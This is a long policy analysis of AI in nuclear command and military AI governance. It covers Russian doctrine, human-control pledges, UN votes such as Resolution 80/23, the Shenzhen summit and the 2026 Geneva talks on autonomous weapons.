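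Podvig and Starchak explain the lack of a nuclear response differently. Podvig says the attack threatened neither Russia's sovereignty nor its ability to retaliate, which rests on ballistic missiles, while bombers play "at best a supporting role". He also thinks Ukraine was careful, because it seems to have targeted bombers that were taking part in the war and spared the newer Tu-160s, which Russia reportedly had not used against Ukraine. Starchak emphasises that Russia itself had turned its bombers into conventional weapons in practice, and so into legitimate targets, by firing conventional cruise missiles from them, first in Syria and then in Ukraine.

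Podvig's explanation fits the doctrine better, since the doctrine still counts air-based weapons among Russia's nuclear forces. The attack also fell outside the clause on massed drones, because that clause requires the drones to cross Russia's border and these took off inside the country. But Moscow could have stretched the clauses on disrupted retaliation or joint attack to cover it if it had wanted to. It seems very unlikely that launching the drones from outside Russia would have led to nuclear war.

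The attacks weaken the prediction by Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov in their 2017 chapter that air and missile strikes on such radars, bombers and submarines "would most likely cause rapid escalation to a nuclear war". But their prediction was about a war between Russia and NATO, not attacks by a country without nuclear weapons. Russian leaders apparently cared more about who was attacking and what Russia had left than about the kind of target, which is reassuring only when the attacker is weak.

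The next target could also be more important. Starchak warns that drones could attack missile submarines in port or land-based missiles at known positions. In *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, Hoffmann argues that destroying a docked submarine would cross a much higher threshold than destroying bombers. AI would make such an attack easier mainly by helping more drones get past the defences. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukraine's Defence Ministry had said by June 2026 that it was using AI to plan routes around Russian radars, air defences and jammers.

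### Will AI make the rest visible?

Destroying parked bombers is little evidence that anyone could find launchers in a forest or submarines under the ice, and Horowitz doubts that anyone could. To disarm a country, an attacker would have to track all its mobile launchers at once, pass their positions to the weapons and hit them before they moved, while the defender did everything possible to hide them. He thinks so many things could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate, except perhaps in a complete surprise attack.

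Physical limits make submarines hard to track with underwater drones. The drones are too small to carry much power, and they can't easily report a contact in real time because radio waves hardly travel through seawater. According to Horowitz, tracking even British or Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would take so many sensors that it would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. Russian submarines are even harder to track because they can fire from waters close to home, such as the Barents Sea.

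Chernavskikh and Palayer reach a similar conclusion, citing a 2025 study by the American political scientist Charles Glaser. They expect large and varied arsenals such as Russia's to stay fairly secure in the near term, and smaller ones such as Pakistan's or North Korea's to become more vulnerable. This fits the calculation above. With 20 launchers instead of 100, about 15 warheads would survive the attack in the worst row, and defences that could stop 50 would stop them all.

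These doubts depend partly on how fast technology improves, as Horowitz acknowledges. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers predicted, on average, that an algorithm able to do mathematical research was about 45 years away, but AI was doing such research within nine years. Forecasts that software will stay too weak to analyse all the sensor data therefore deserve little trust. Obstacles unrelated to software, such as batteries, seawater and missile flight times, are a much better reason to expect submarines and launchers to stay hidden.

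Russia could still behave dangerously if it only believed that its forces were becoming visible. Horowitz argues that governments confident in their ability to retaliate have little reason to take risks with AI in nuclear forces, while those that feel vulnerable are more tempted to adopt launch on warning, give local commanders authority to fire, or rely on automation. He suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon may come from its sense of conventional weakness. He also expects overconfidence in a technology to be most dangerous while it is new. An American president might then overrate the software that tracks Russian launchers, and Russian generals might overrate it too.

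### The missing data

Neither the optimists nor the pessimists have measurements from real nuclear forces. To replace the invented numbers in the tables, an analyst would need to know:

- what share of the launchers on patrol an adversary can see at any moment, and how long it can follow each one
- how many of its sightings are decoys or ordinary trucks
- how long it takes from a sighting to the arrival of a weapon, and how often the weapon hits a moving launcher
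- how far away sensors can hear a submarine on patrol, and how soon they lose it again
- how many warheads interceptors stop when decoys accompany them

No government has all of this information. The United States knows which Russian launchers it has seen but not how many it has missed, while Russia knows where its launchers are but not which ones the United States has seen. Each could learn more by testing itself. For example, Russia could give a team commercial satellite images and good software to hunt for Russian launchers without inside information. Either government would keep its results secret, especially bad ones.

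Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs that Russia's launchers are becoming easier to find. One would be how long mobile launchers for conventional missiles survive in Ukraine after a drone first spots them. Another would be a change in Russian practice, such as more frequent patrols, large orders for decoys, or putting new missiles in silos instead of on trucks. In the example, an attacker that finds half the launchers still faces 170 warheads. Evidence that a real attacker could track 90 percent of the launchers for an hour, through cloud and among decoys, would be a good reason to abandon Arbatov's order of work and negotiate about sensors and missile defence at once.

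## Should nuclear powers promise human control over nuclear weapons?

Promising that people, not software, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons is simpler than negotiating limits on sensors, launchers or interceptors, which takes years. By mid-2026, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made this promise in some form. Yet none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted in favour when the UN General Assembly demanded human control in December 2025. Russian diplomats and analysts have several reasons for distrusting such promises. Most of these reasons are weaker than they look, but a more serious concern is that the person at the console may accept the computer's output without questioning it.

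### What the promises cover

In January 2021 an American government commission recommended that the main nuclear states affirm that only people can authorise nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The United States, Britain and France made a joint promise in an August 2022 paper for the treaty's review conference. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a shorter version. India and Pakistan have since made similar statements.

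People often shorten the promise to "a human in the loop". Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, this means a person must choose the target and authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated attack, but the machine can begin it without approval. The nuclear powers have not agreed on shared definitions. Saltini found in 2023 that all five accepted the idea of a human in the loop, but it was unclear how far they agreed on its meaning.

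The wordings differ most in how much of the path from alarm to launch they cover:

| Text | Who stands behind it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Defence act for fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | The execution of the president's decisions |
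| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 countries | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole |
| Report to the treaty's members, 2026 | Russia | "The field of nuclear weapons", in which human judgment is decisive |

Suppose software classifies a radar signal as an attack and sends the alarm to a president without an officer checking it, and the president orders a launch. Biden and Xi's wording allows this because a person made the decision, and Congress's wording allows it too. The 2022 wording does not, because nobody controlled the step that informed the president.

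Russia may already come close to this case. According to Podvig, the most serious alarms may reach the General Staff's command centre automatically, with officers checking them afterwards. That would give Moscow a practical reason to avoid the 2022 wording, though its diplomats have given other reasons.

### What Russia has said on its own

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western promise, as reported in The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. China did so six months later in Xi's statement with Biden, but Russia did not.

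That September, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a text on military AI that included the 2022 promise almost word for word. The United States, Britain and France were the only permanent members of the Security Council to endorse it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025).

Russia instead described its position in a comment to the UN on military AI, which the Arms Control Association dates to December 2024. Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force is responsible. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them.

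Russia made its clearest statement on nuclear weapons in the national report it submitted before the treaty's review conference of April and May 2026. It wrote that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment" in the nuclear field, with strict control by the highest military and political leaders. It called this approach "an absolute constant" that technological progress does not change. The newsletter article *Messages from Moscow* (strategicsimplicity, 2026) welcomed the passage as the first Russian statement that its author knew of to match the Western and Chinese promises.

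Russia's statement is a real but loose promise. Russian doctrine already reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, so the new part is "involvement and judgment", which could also cover the analysis of warnings. But the passage does not mention AI, and "decisive" lets Moscow judge how much involvement is enough. Russia also made the statement alone. According to the newsletter, it ruled out work on reducing nuclear risks within the group of five nuclear powers in the same report.

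### Resolution 80/23

Mexico began consultations on a UN resolution in July 2025. It tried to make the text easy to accept by proposing no new negotiations and asking for no money. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December.

In its operative part, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are gone. It then urged nuclear-weapon states to do three more specific things:

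- publish national policies that affirm human control and explain how they put it into practice
- state in those policies that AI systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves
- tell international forums about these measures voluntarily, as far as national security allows

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. This one put the subject on the agenda of the next session, which opened in September 2026.

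The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* records. The Western votes look especially odd because the Assembly had taken note of the United States', Britain's and France's own promises in the preamble.

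Some governments that agreed with the resolution's aim were worried by its paragraph on AI's technical weaknesses, such as malfunctions, intrusion and invented facts. Only 104 countries supported that paragraph in a separate vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph in committee. Its delegate thought the paragraph confused ordinary digital faults with those specific to AI, and might exaggerate the chance that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

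### Russian and Western reasons for voting no

Russia's delegate explained the vote in advance on 30 October, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. According to the automatic English transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), he had four objections:

- Governments should not separate AI in nuclear command from the rest of strategic stability.
- The subject is extremely sensitive, so mainly the countries with nuclear weapons should discuss it.
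- The resolution was premature, because it prejudged wider talks on military AI.
- Nobody has agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any promise would be speculative and open to many readings.

The United States, Britain and France gave an almost entirely different explanation the next day. In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered by France, they complained that Mexico's text did not say enough about AI's possible benefits and repeated their 2022 promise. The three countries rejected Mexico's text, whereas Russia rejected the idea of making a declaration at that point.

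Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the American vote to Donald Trump's ambition to dominate AI and his officials' dislike of global rules for it. These motives probably played a part, but they cannot explain why Britain and France voted the same way for the same stated reason.

The Western complaint about benefits is accurate, since the Assembly mentioned AI's opportunities mainly as a help to disarmament, for instance in verification, and not as a way to improve warning. But it is a weak reason for voting no, because Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about the benefits and voted in favour, while Japan, which wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, abstained. The scope of the demand may have mattered more to the three governments, though they did not say so. The Assembly asked for control over whole systems and for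 published policies on how governments ensure it, which went further than their own promise of control over critical actions.

Russia's point about definitions has some merit. Warning systems have used automatic programs for decades, and officials could argue for years about which of these programs count as AI. India, which abstained, raised a similar difficulty, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). But India's delegate said plainly that people would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

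India was right that the launch decision needs no definition of AI, because "no launch without an order from a person" excludes every machine, whether it runs a neural network or a simple timer. Definitions matter for the earlier steps, where software sorts signals and proposes options. Russia called such declarations speculative, but less than six months later it issued one itself without defining any of its terms.

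The claim that the resolution came too early is the weakest of the four. A promise is easiest to make before anyone has built the system it rules out, because afterwards a government has to dismantle that system.

Moscow has a better case for talks among nuclear powers, because only they can change how their weapons work. Even Australia, which supported the resolution, stressed the nuclear powers' special responsibility. But Russia had refused to pursue risk reduction within the group of five, which leaves few forums for the talks it says it wants. Arbatov's objection that comprehensive deals delay simple ones also applies to Russia's demand to treat AI together with all of strategic stability.

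### Is the American proposal cynical?

Stefanovich calls the American proposals cynical because Washington urges others to promise human control while planning to use AI in its own nuclear command. He also thinks the proposals ignore how sensitive the field is.

The two American policies are compatible. Washington promised to keep people in control of the important steps in nuclear command, not to keep AI out of it. A country can use software to sort radar signals and still have officers check the results, as Russia does.

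Differences between the American wordings strengthen the charge. The 2022 promise and the Trump administration's report of May 2026 both cover "informing" the president, but Congress's version requires human action only in carrying out his decisions. That would leave the Pentagon free to automate much of the analysis before them. If it did, the president would still formally make the decision but would depend on conclusions that nobody had checked. This is the over-reliance on software that worries Stefanovich himself.

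All five governments have now stated a policy on human control without revealing anything an enemy could use. Sensitivity is therefore a weak reason for refusing to state one, though it is a good reason for not showing foreigners how a command system works.

A promise can still be useful if the motive for proposing it is cynical. If an American official proposed human control only to embarrass Moscow, and Moscow agreed, both countries would still have made the promise.

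### Promises that nobody can check

Because inspectors cannot reliably check software, an adversary would have to take a promise of human control largely on trust.

Russia accepts other promises that cannot be verified. According to strategicsimplicity, Russia's 2026 report listed non-targeting, the practice of not aiming missiles at other nuclear powers in peacetime, among the measures it would continue. Inspectors cannot confirm a missile's programmed target, and a crew can change it in minutes. If Moscow sees value in that promise, lack of verification is not a sufficient reason to reject a promise of human control over nuclear weapons.

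The lack of verification matters less when a government has little to gain by cheating, and it would gain little from fully automatic launch. Such a system, like the automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet leaders never adopted, deters an attack on a country's leaders only if the attacker knows about it. A secret system would therefore carry all the risk of an accident without deterring anyone, and the government could not announce it without openly breaking the promise.

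Cheating on the "informing" part is far more tempting, because software that replaces a team of analysts saves just as much time and staff when its use is secret. A general might not even consider this cheating, because an officer still presses a button at the end. The promise is therefore less believable for informing decisions, where it could do the most good, than for the parts where it changes least.

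### An officer who believes the screen

A more basic objection is that a person in the chain guarantees nothing if the assumptions behind the system are wrong. Russia Matters attributes this objection to Saltini in its summary of the European Leadership Network's study of the five nuclear powers. That attribution is doubtful because the summary shifts midway from the study's findings to a much more sceptical commentary in a different voice, and Saltini's own recommendations include official talks on keeping human control.

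The argument is a good one. Leaders already depend on information that computers have processed when they make decisions, so AI changes only how much they depend on it. The design of the command network matters more than how advanced its software is. Sound judgement also rests on assumptions, and an officer will not help much if they cannot infer that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

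The last point refers to the Soviet false alarm that Stanislav Petrov recognised in September 1983. Petrov had several reasons for his judgment, and a machine could have applied some of them. The case is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that people must stay in the loop than is usually claimed.

A programmer could easily have written rules against treating a handful of missiles as a real attack, or against accepting a satellite warning before radar confirmed it. With such rules, an unattended computer might have classified the alarm as false, as Petrov did. Another officer who didn't share his assumption about how a nuclear war would start might have passed the alarm on as genuine.

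His assumption was also right partly by luck. If the same fault had produced hundreds of false missile detections, the number would have been a reason to believe the alarm, because it would have matched the massive surprise attack he had been trained to expect.

But Petrov also distrusted the new satellite system, and the satellite image showed no launch. Designers do not usually program a system to treat its own alarms as possibly false. Petrov could doubt the alarm without anyone having foreseen this particular fault, which is the best reason to want a person there. Podvig's view that other officers would also have recognised the alarm as false supports this, since it suggests that the doubt did not depend on Petrov being unusual.

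AI could weaken that suspicion simply by working well. The number of false alarms that get past an officer is

false alarms × (1 − share that the officer rejects).

With invented numbers:

| | False alarms in ten years | Officer rejects | False alarms that get past him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 10 | 99% | One in 100 years |
| New software | 2 | 90% | One in 50 years |
| New software, with a more sceptical officer | 2 | 99% | One in 500 years |

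In the second row, the software makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the danger doubles because the officer has learned to trust it. Both countries would be keeping a promise to have a human in the loop. The new software would reduce the danger only if the officer rejected more than 95 percent of false alarms, while seeing only one every five years. No government has made a promise about that percentage, and few could measure it.

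The 1983 incident shows that a person can catch an error, but needs an independent source of information, time, and reasons to doubt. A promise that only requires a person to be present doesn't guarantee any of these. This is a reason to make the promise more demanding, but not to drop it.

### The case for the promise

The best argument for human control is that people, unlike machines, refuse orders that look wrong. When Soviet command centres received a mistaken alert order in the mid-1970s, each had a separate chance to catch the error, and all but one did. A fully automatic network would have carried out the order at every centre at once.

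People are also slow, which helps prevent mistaken launches. When an officer telephones another command post or a president asks a question, the delay gives people time in which they can discover that an alarm is false. For a country that can retaliate after an attack has landed, a delay does much less harm than a mistaken launch.

A mutual promise would also weaken the pressure to automate that Kozyulin describes, because each side would have less reason to fear a faster, automated opponent. Saltini built two crisis exercises around this kind of fear, in which players suspected that an adversary had brought AI into nuclear command. An outright refusal to make the promise would increase such suspicion, although a promise cannot remove it.

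A promise can also have an effect inside a government. Officers who object to a new system can point to the published policy, and a ministry has to explain why a contract is consistent with it. This doesn't require foreign inspectors, but it does require specific wording, so the Assembly's request for published policies on how human control works may be more useful than its general demand.

The promise has spread, which suggests that asking governments to make it helps. Three countries made it in 2022 and China joined in 2024. Pakistan has urged all nuclear powers to endorse it. India's foreign secretary repeated his country's version in February 2026, and Russia's version followed that spring. Each government had its own reasons, so nobody can say how much was due to pressure from the others. But it has become hard for a nuclear power to say openly that it might let a machine decide whether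 to use nuclear weapons.

However, the narrow promise that humans will make the launch decision probably changes little, because governments give up so little by making it. There is little evidence that any government wants software to start a nuclear war. The 2022 wording is much better because it also covers the warning and analysis on which a decision depends.

Saltini also wants the five powers to agree quickly on a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into nuclear command, with a scoring system to decide which models those are. Her main concern is large language models, because it is hard to trace how they reach a conclusion. The moratorium would directly address the problem of officers believing what they see on screen, by keeping the least transparent software out of nuclear command. But it would also face Russia's two real difficulties, since governments would have to define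 the forbidden models and then trust one another not to use them. Models have become far more capable since she wrote in 2023, so armed forces also have more reason to want them.

### The Shenzhen summit

In November 2026 Russia seemed about to get the kind of talks it had asked for. On 11 November the South China Morning Post, citing people "familiar with the matter", reported that Russia, China and the United States were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals (The Moscow Times, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use*, 2026).

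Negotiators preparing for a meeting of the three presidents in Shenzhen the following week had narrowed the agenda to subjects on which they might agree. AI in nuclear command was still on it, but the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons had largely dropped off. China reportedly wanted Moscow and Washington to settle the war between themselves, and Washington and Pyongyang to deal with the Korean question. If the report was accurate, keeping AI on the agenda was a considerable change, because in July the Arms Control Association had found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

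Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met on 19 November and issued a "peace declaration". They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, without saying when it would start. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) lists the declaration's other points as UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts, and reports no commitment on AI.

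Trump and Xi discussed AI, and Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for it were good. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, was also cautious about whether formal arms control talks would follow. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric".

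The summit is a useful test of what Russia had told the UN a year earlier. Only nuclear powers took part, and they could discuss AI alongside every other question of strategic stability, as Moscow had wanted. They were not constrained by Mexico's wording or a vote of the General Assembly. If the newspaper's sources were right, the three governments had chosen AI because it was one of the easier subjects.

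Each of them had also already promised some form of human control, so a joint sentence no more specific than the Biden–Xi statement would not have required any of them to change its policy. The most likely explanations are that they wanted something more specific and could not agree on the wording in time, or that the newspaper's sources exaggerated how far the talks had got. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that officials from the three countries would stay in contact, so the promised dialogue on nuclear risks could still take up AI.

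## Which rules for military AI, and in which forum?

While the three presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, diplomats in Geneva were arguing about weapons that choose their own targets. Russia's policy on these weapons has been much steadier than its policy on AI in nuclear command. Russia holds that the existing laws of war already cover them and that governments should not write a new treaty. It thinks any discussion belongs in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single country can block a decision.

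### The case against a new treaty

The convention has 128 member countries and restricts particular weapons, such as land mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years, and since 2017 they have done so in a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

Russia's delegate explained the policy at length on 1 November 2023, before the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons. According to the official record, United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), he made four main arguments:

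- The Geneva group is the "only and best forum", because all the key countries take part and it balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests.
- International law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and does not need updating.
- These weapons are useful for defence, against terrorists and against mines, and can make fewer errors than human operators.
- Ethics and human rights cannot be the only grounds for banning a type of weapon.

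He therefore opposed both a binding treaty and a moratorium, though he said Russia was willing to discuss in Geneva how to apply the existing rules.

The argument about law is correct but incomplete. Whatever weapon they use, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These duties are hard to apply when software picks the target and the moment. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a district for tanks. He checks for civilians at noon, and at six the drone finds a tank beside a bus. The law requires him to take precautions, but it doesn't specify how many hours his check remains valid or how large the district may be. A treaty could set such limits. Most governments at the 2026 conference argued that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting, according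 to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The claim about errors relied on presentations about defence, terrorism and mines to the Geneva group. Some of these are easy cases, because a machine that clears mines or shoots down incoming shells seldom has to judge whether someone is a civilian. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how a drone that hunts people in a town would perform.

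In the argument about ethics, the delegate referred to "the principles of humanity" and "the demands of public conscience". Both phrases come from a clause that a Russian diplomat, Fyodor Martens, proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899 to protect people in situations that the written rules had not foreseen. Russia can still reasonably deny that the Martens clause bans any weapon by itself, but the clause is an argument for writing new rules when a new kind of weapon appears.

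### What Russia means by autonomy and control

In working papers for the Geneva group, Russia has defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned system, other than ordnance, that carries out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. The UN usually describes such weapons much more broadly, as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

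The Russian definition excludes nearly everything that armies use today. If an operator launches a drone, gives it an area to search and then loses contact, a person has been involved, so the drone arguably falls outside the definition even if nobody approved the attack. The definition also excludes ordnance. This resolves Kozyulin's concern that a loose definition could cover the Topol-M missile, but it could also exclude drones that explode on their targets, because an army can call them munitions.

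Russia accepts human control over weapons in principle but wants each government to decide how to exercise it. Its working papers do not require a person to approve every attack. A military could also exercise control by limiting the kinds of target, the time and the area in advance, and by keeping the ability to intervene or switch the weapon off.

Russia and many of the treaty's supporters want limits on the same things, but they disagree about whether a treaty should oblige governments to keep those limits. Under the Russian approach, a government could drop a limit in the middle of a war without breaking any commitment to other countries. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase that Russia rejects as undefined.

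### The votes in New York

The General Assembly cannot make binding law on weapons, but supporters of a treaty have used it to get around the veto in Geneva. Russia voted against all four of these resolutions in the disarmament committee:

| Year | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2024 | AI in the military domain | 165 | 2 | 6 |
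| 2025 | AI in the military domain | 166 | 5 | 5 |

These are all committee votes. The full Assembly votes again some weeks later, and the numbers usually change a little. In 2026 support for the resolution on autonomous weapons was at about the same level, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. (That figure could be from the committee or from the full Assembly.)

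Russia's main objection in 2023 was that the resolution would move the subject from Geneva to the UN and undermine the expert group. The next year, Austria and its 26 co-sponsors tried to answer this by proposing only two days of consultations in New York, to be held "in full complementarity" with the Geneva group. All UN members, the Red Cross and civil society could attend. Russia still voted no, which was consistent with its opposition to any second forum, but it was harder to argue that two days of talks would undermine the expert group.

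The resolutions passed by large majorities partly because they asked for little. A few heavily armed countries successfully demanded a narrower text in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The campaign was disappointed that the resolution did not call for treaty negotiations. A state can therefore vote for such a resolution without supporting a treaty. The United States voted in favour in 2023 while saying that the time was not right to negotiate one.

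The forum argument applies less well to the resolutions on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the 2024 version, which asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. The Geneva group's mandate covers only autonomous weapons, so the resolution did not move the group's subject to New York. Only North Korea joined Russia in voting no. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that even Belarus, Iran and Syria abstained.

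In its later comment to the UN on military AI, Russia objected to undefined terms such as "meaningful human control". That would be a good reason to oppose a treaty that used such terms carelessly, but it is a poor reason to oppose collecting governments' views, which might show what each government means by them.

In 2025 the committee's resolution authorised a three-day meeting of governments on military AI the following year. Russia voted against it on 6 November. A week earlier, Russia had criticised the resolution on AI in nuclear command (80/23), partly for prejudging wider talks on military AI, yet the three-day meeting was meant for such talks. Russia may have wanted to hold them elsewhere, but no other forum open to every country was dealing with the whole subject.

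By then, more countries voted no with Russia. They were Israel, Burundi, North Korea and the United States, which had supported the 2024 version. According to Klare, the American delegation feared "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Russia's complaints had instead been about forums and definitions.

### Rules written without Russia

The Netherlands and South Korea also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). They held the first in The Hague in February 2023 and did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at that summit. More than 50 countries have since endorsed the declaration, but Russia has not.

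The exclusion soon affected the UN. In 2023 Russia voted against two paragraphs in the preamble to the resolution on autonomous weapons. Iran's delegate complained that one of them referred to an event "that intentionally excludes certain member States from participation". He did not name the event, but the Hague summit fits the description.

The American declaration is very close to what Russia says it wants. It is voluntary, is based on existing humanitarian law, and leaves each government to carry it out without a treaty or foreign inspectors. Governments that endorse it say they will review new weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

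The dispute is therefore mostly about who wrote the rules and who took part in the discussions. Russia's complaint is legitimate, because a government that had no part in drafting a text can suspect that the drafters chose standards their own armed forces already meet. But Russia could have reduced its grounds for complaint by publishing its own version, as it did in 2026 with its statement on human judgment in nuclear weapons.

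The summits have lost some of their influence anyway. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the about 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not. It is now harder to describe REAIM as a way for Washington to impose its rules.

### The institutes on rules

Many Russian military writers defend their government's freedom to develop AI as protection against American dominance. A country trying to catch up has little reason to accept limits that would leave its rival ahead. This reasoning could make sense for a treaty written in Washington, but it fits the Geneva proposal badly, because Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wrote it, and the United States also opposed it.

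Some specialists want more rules than the diplomats do. Burenok, for example, wants an international agreement on military AI and dismisses ethical principles without a mechanism to back them. By the same reasoning, Russia's preference for letting each government decide how to ensure human control is inadequate.

Stefanovich accepts unilateral promises as first steps and disagrees with Burenok about the value of a promise without enforcement. Neither thinks existing law is enough without further rules.

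Kozyulin was open to binding obligations in 2019 but has since moved close to the official position. One of his objections to a ban is that nobody could verify compliance. Verification would indeed be difficult, because a software update can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one. But some limits would be easier to check. If a treaty prohibited autonomous weapons that target people, for instance, investigators could examine captured drones and the places they had attacked, though they would miss many violations, as investigators of ordinary war crimes do.

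### Geneva, 16 to 21 November 2026

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called on governments to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, but they had not started negotiating one. The convention's review conference that November was the obvious place to begin. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

On the first morning of the conference, Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that the members never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and had to meet informally all week, as Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

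The rest was largely a struggle over a single sentence, the instructions to the expert group. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it changed:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. About a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year.
2. By Thursday evening the main words were in square brackets, which diplomats put around text that they have not agreed on. Someone had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
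3. On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law and add new rules "where appropriate". Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. During the night the supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument", which might or might not bind anyone.
5. At about two in the morning, the text still told the group to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
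6. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of this happened behind closed doors. But Rauf also attributes the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" to Russian insistence. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Reuters journalists saw Russia repeatedly take the floor on the last day with objections and minor amendments. Delegates gossiped that the Russians had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

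The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, so the conference might not have agreed on a treaty even if Russia had not taken part.

The members finally told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Russia argued throughout that existing humanitarian law was enough, so requiring the group to produce a text rather than only discuss the subject was a small concession. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility" (The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

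The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less than the campaigners suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it had a binding treaty. The weakness is in "instrument", which leaves open what the group is writing, and "by consensus", which lets any member block it.

#### Would a treaty without Russia be worth having?

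Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the convention. Norway started such negotiations on cluster munitions in 2007, after talks in Geneva had stalled, and governments adopted a treaty banning the weapons the following year. Rauf thinks a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on what the group achieves by 2028.

Russia's best argument is that if the main producers of autonomous weapons refuse to join a treaty, it would bind mostly countries that were not going to build them. Russia never joined the treaty on cluster munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have used them extensively in the war in Ukraine. The Geneva group at least includes the countries whose behaviour matters most.

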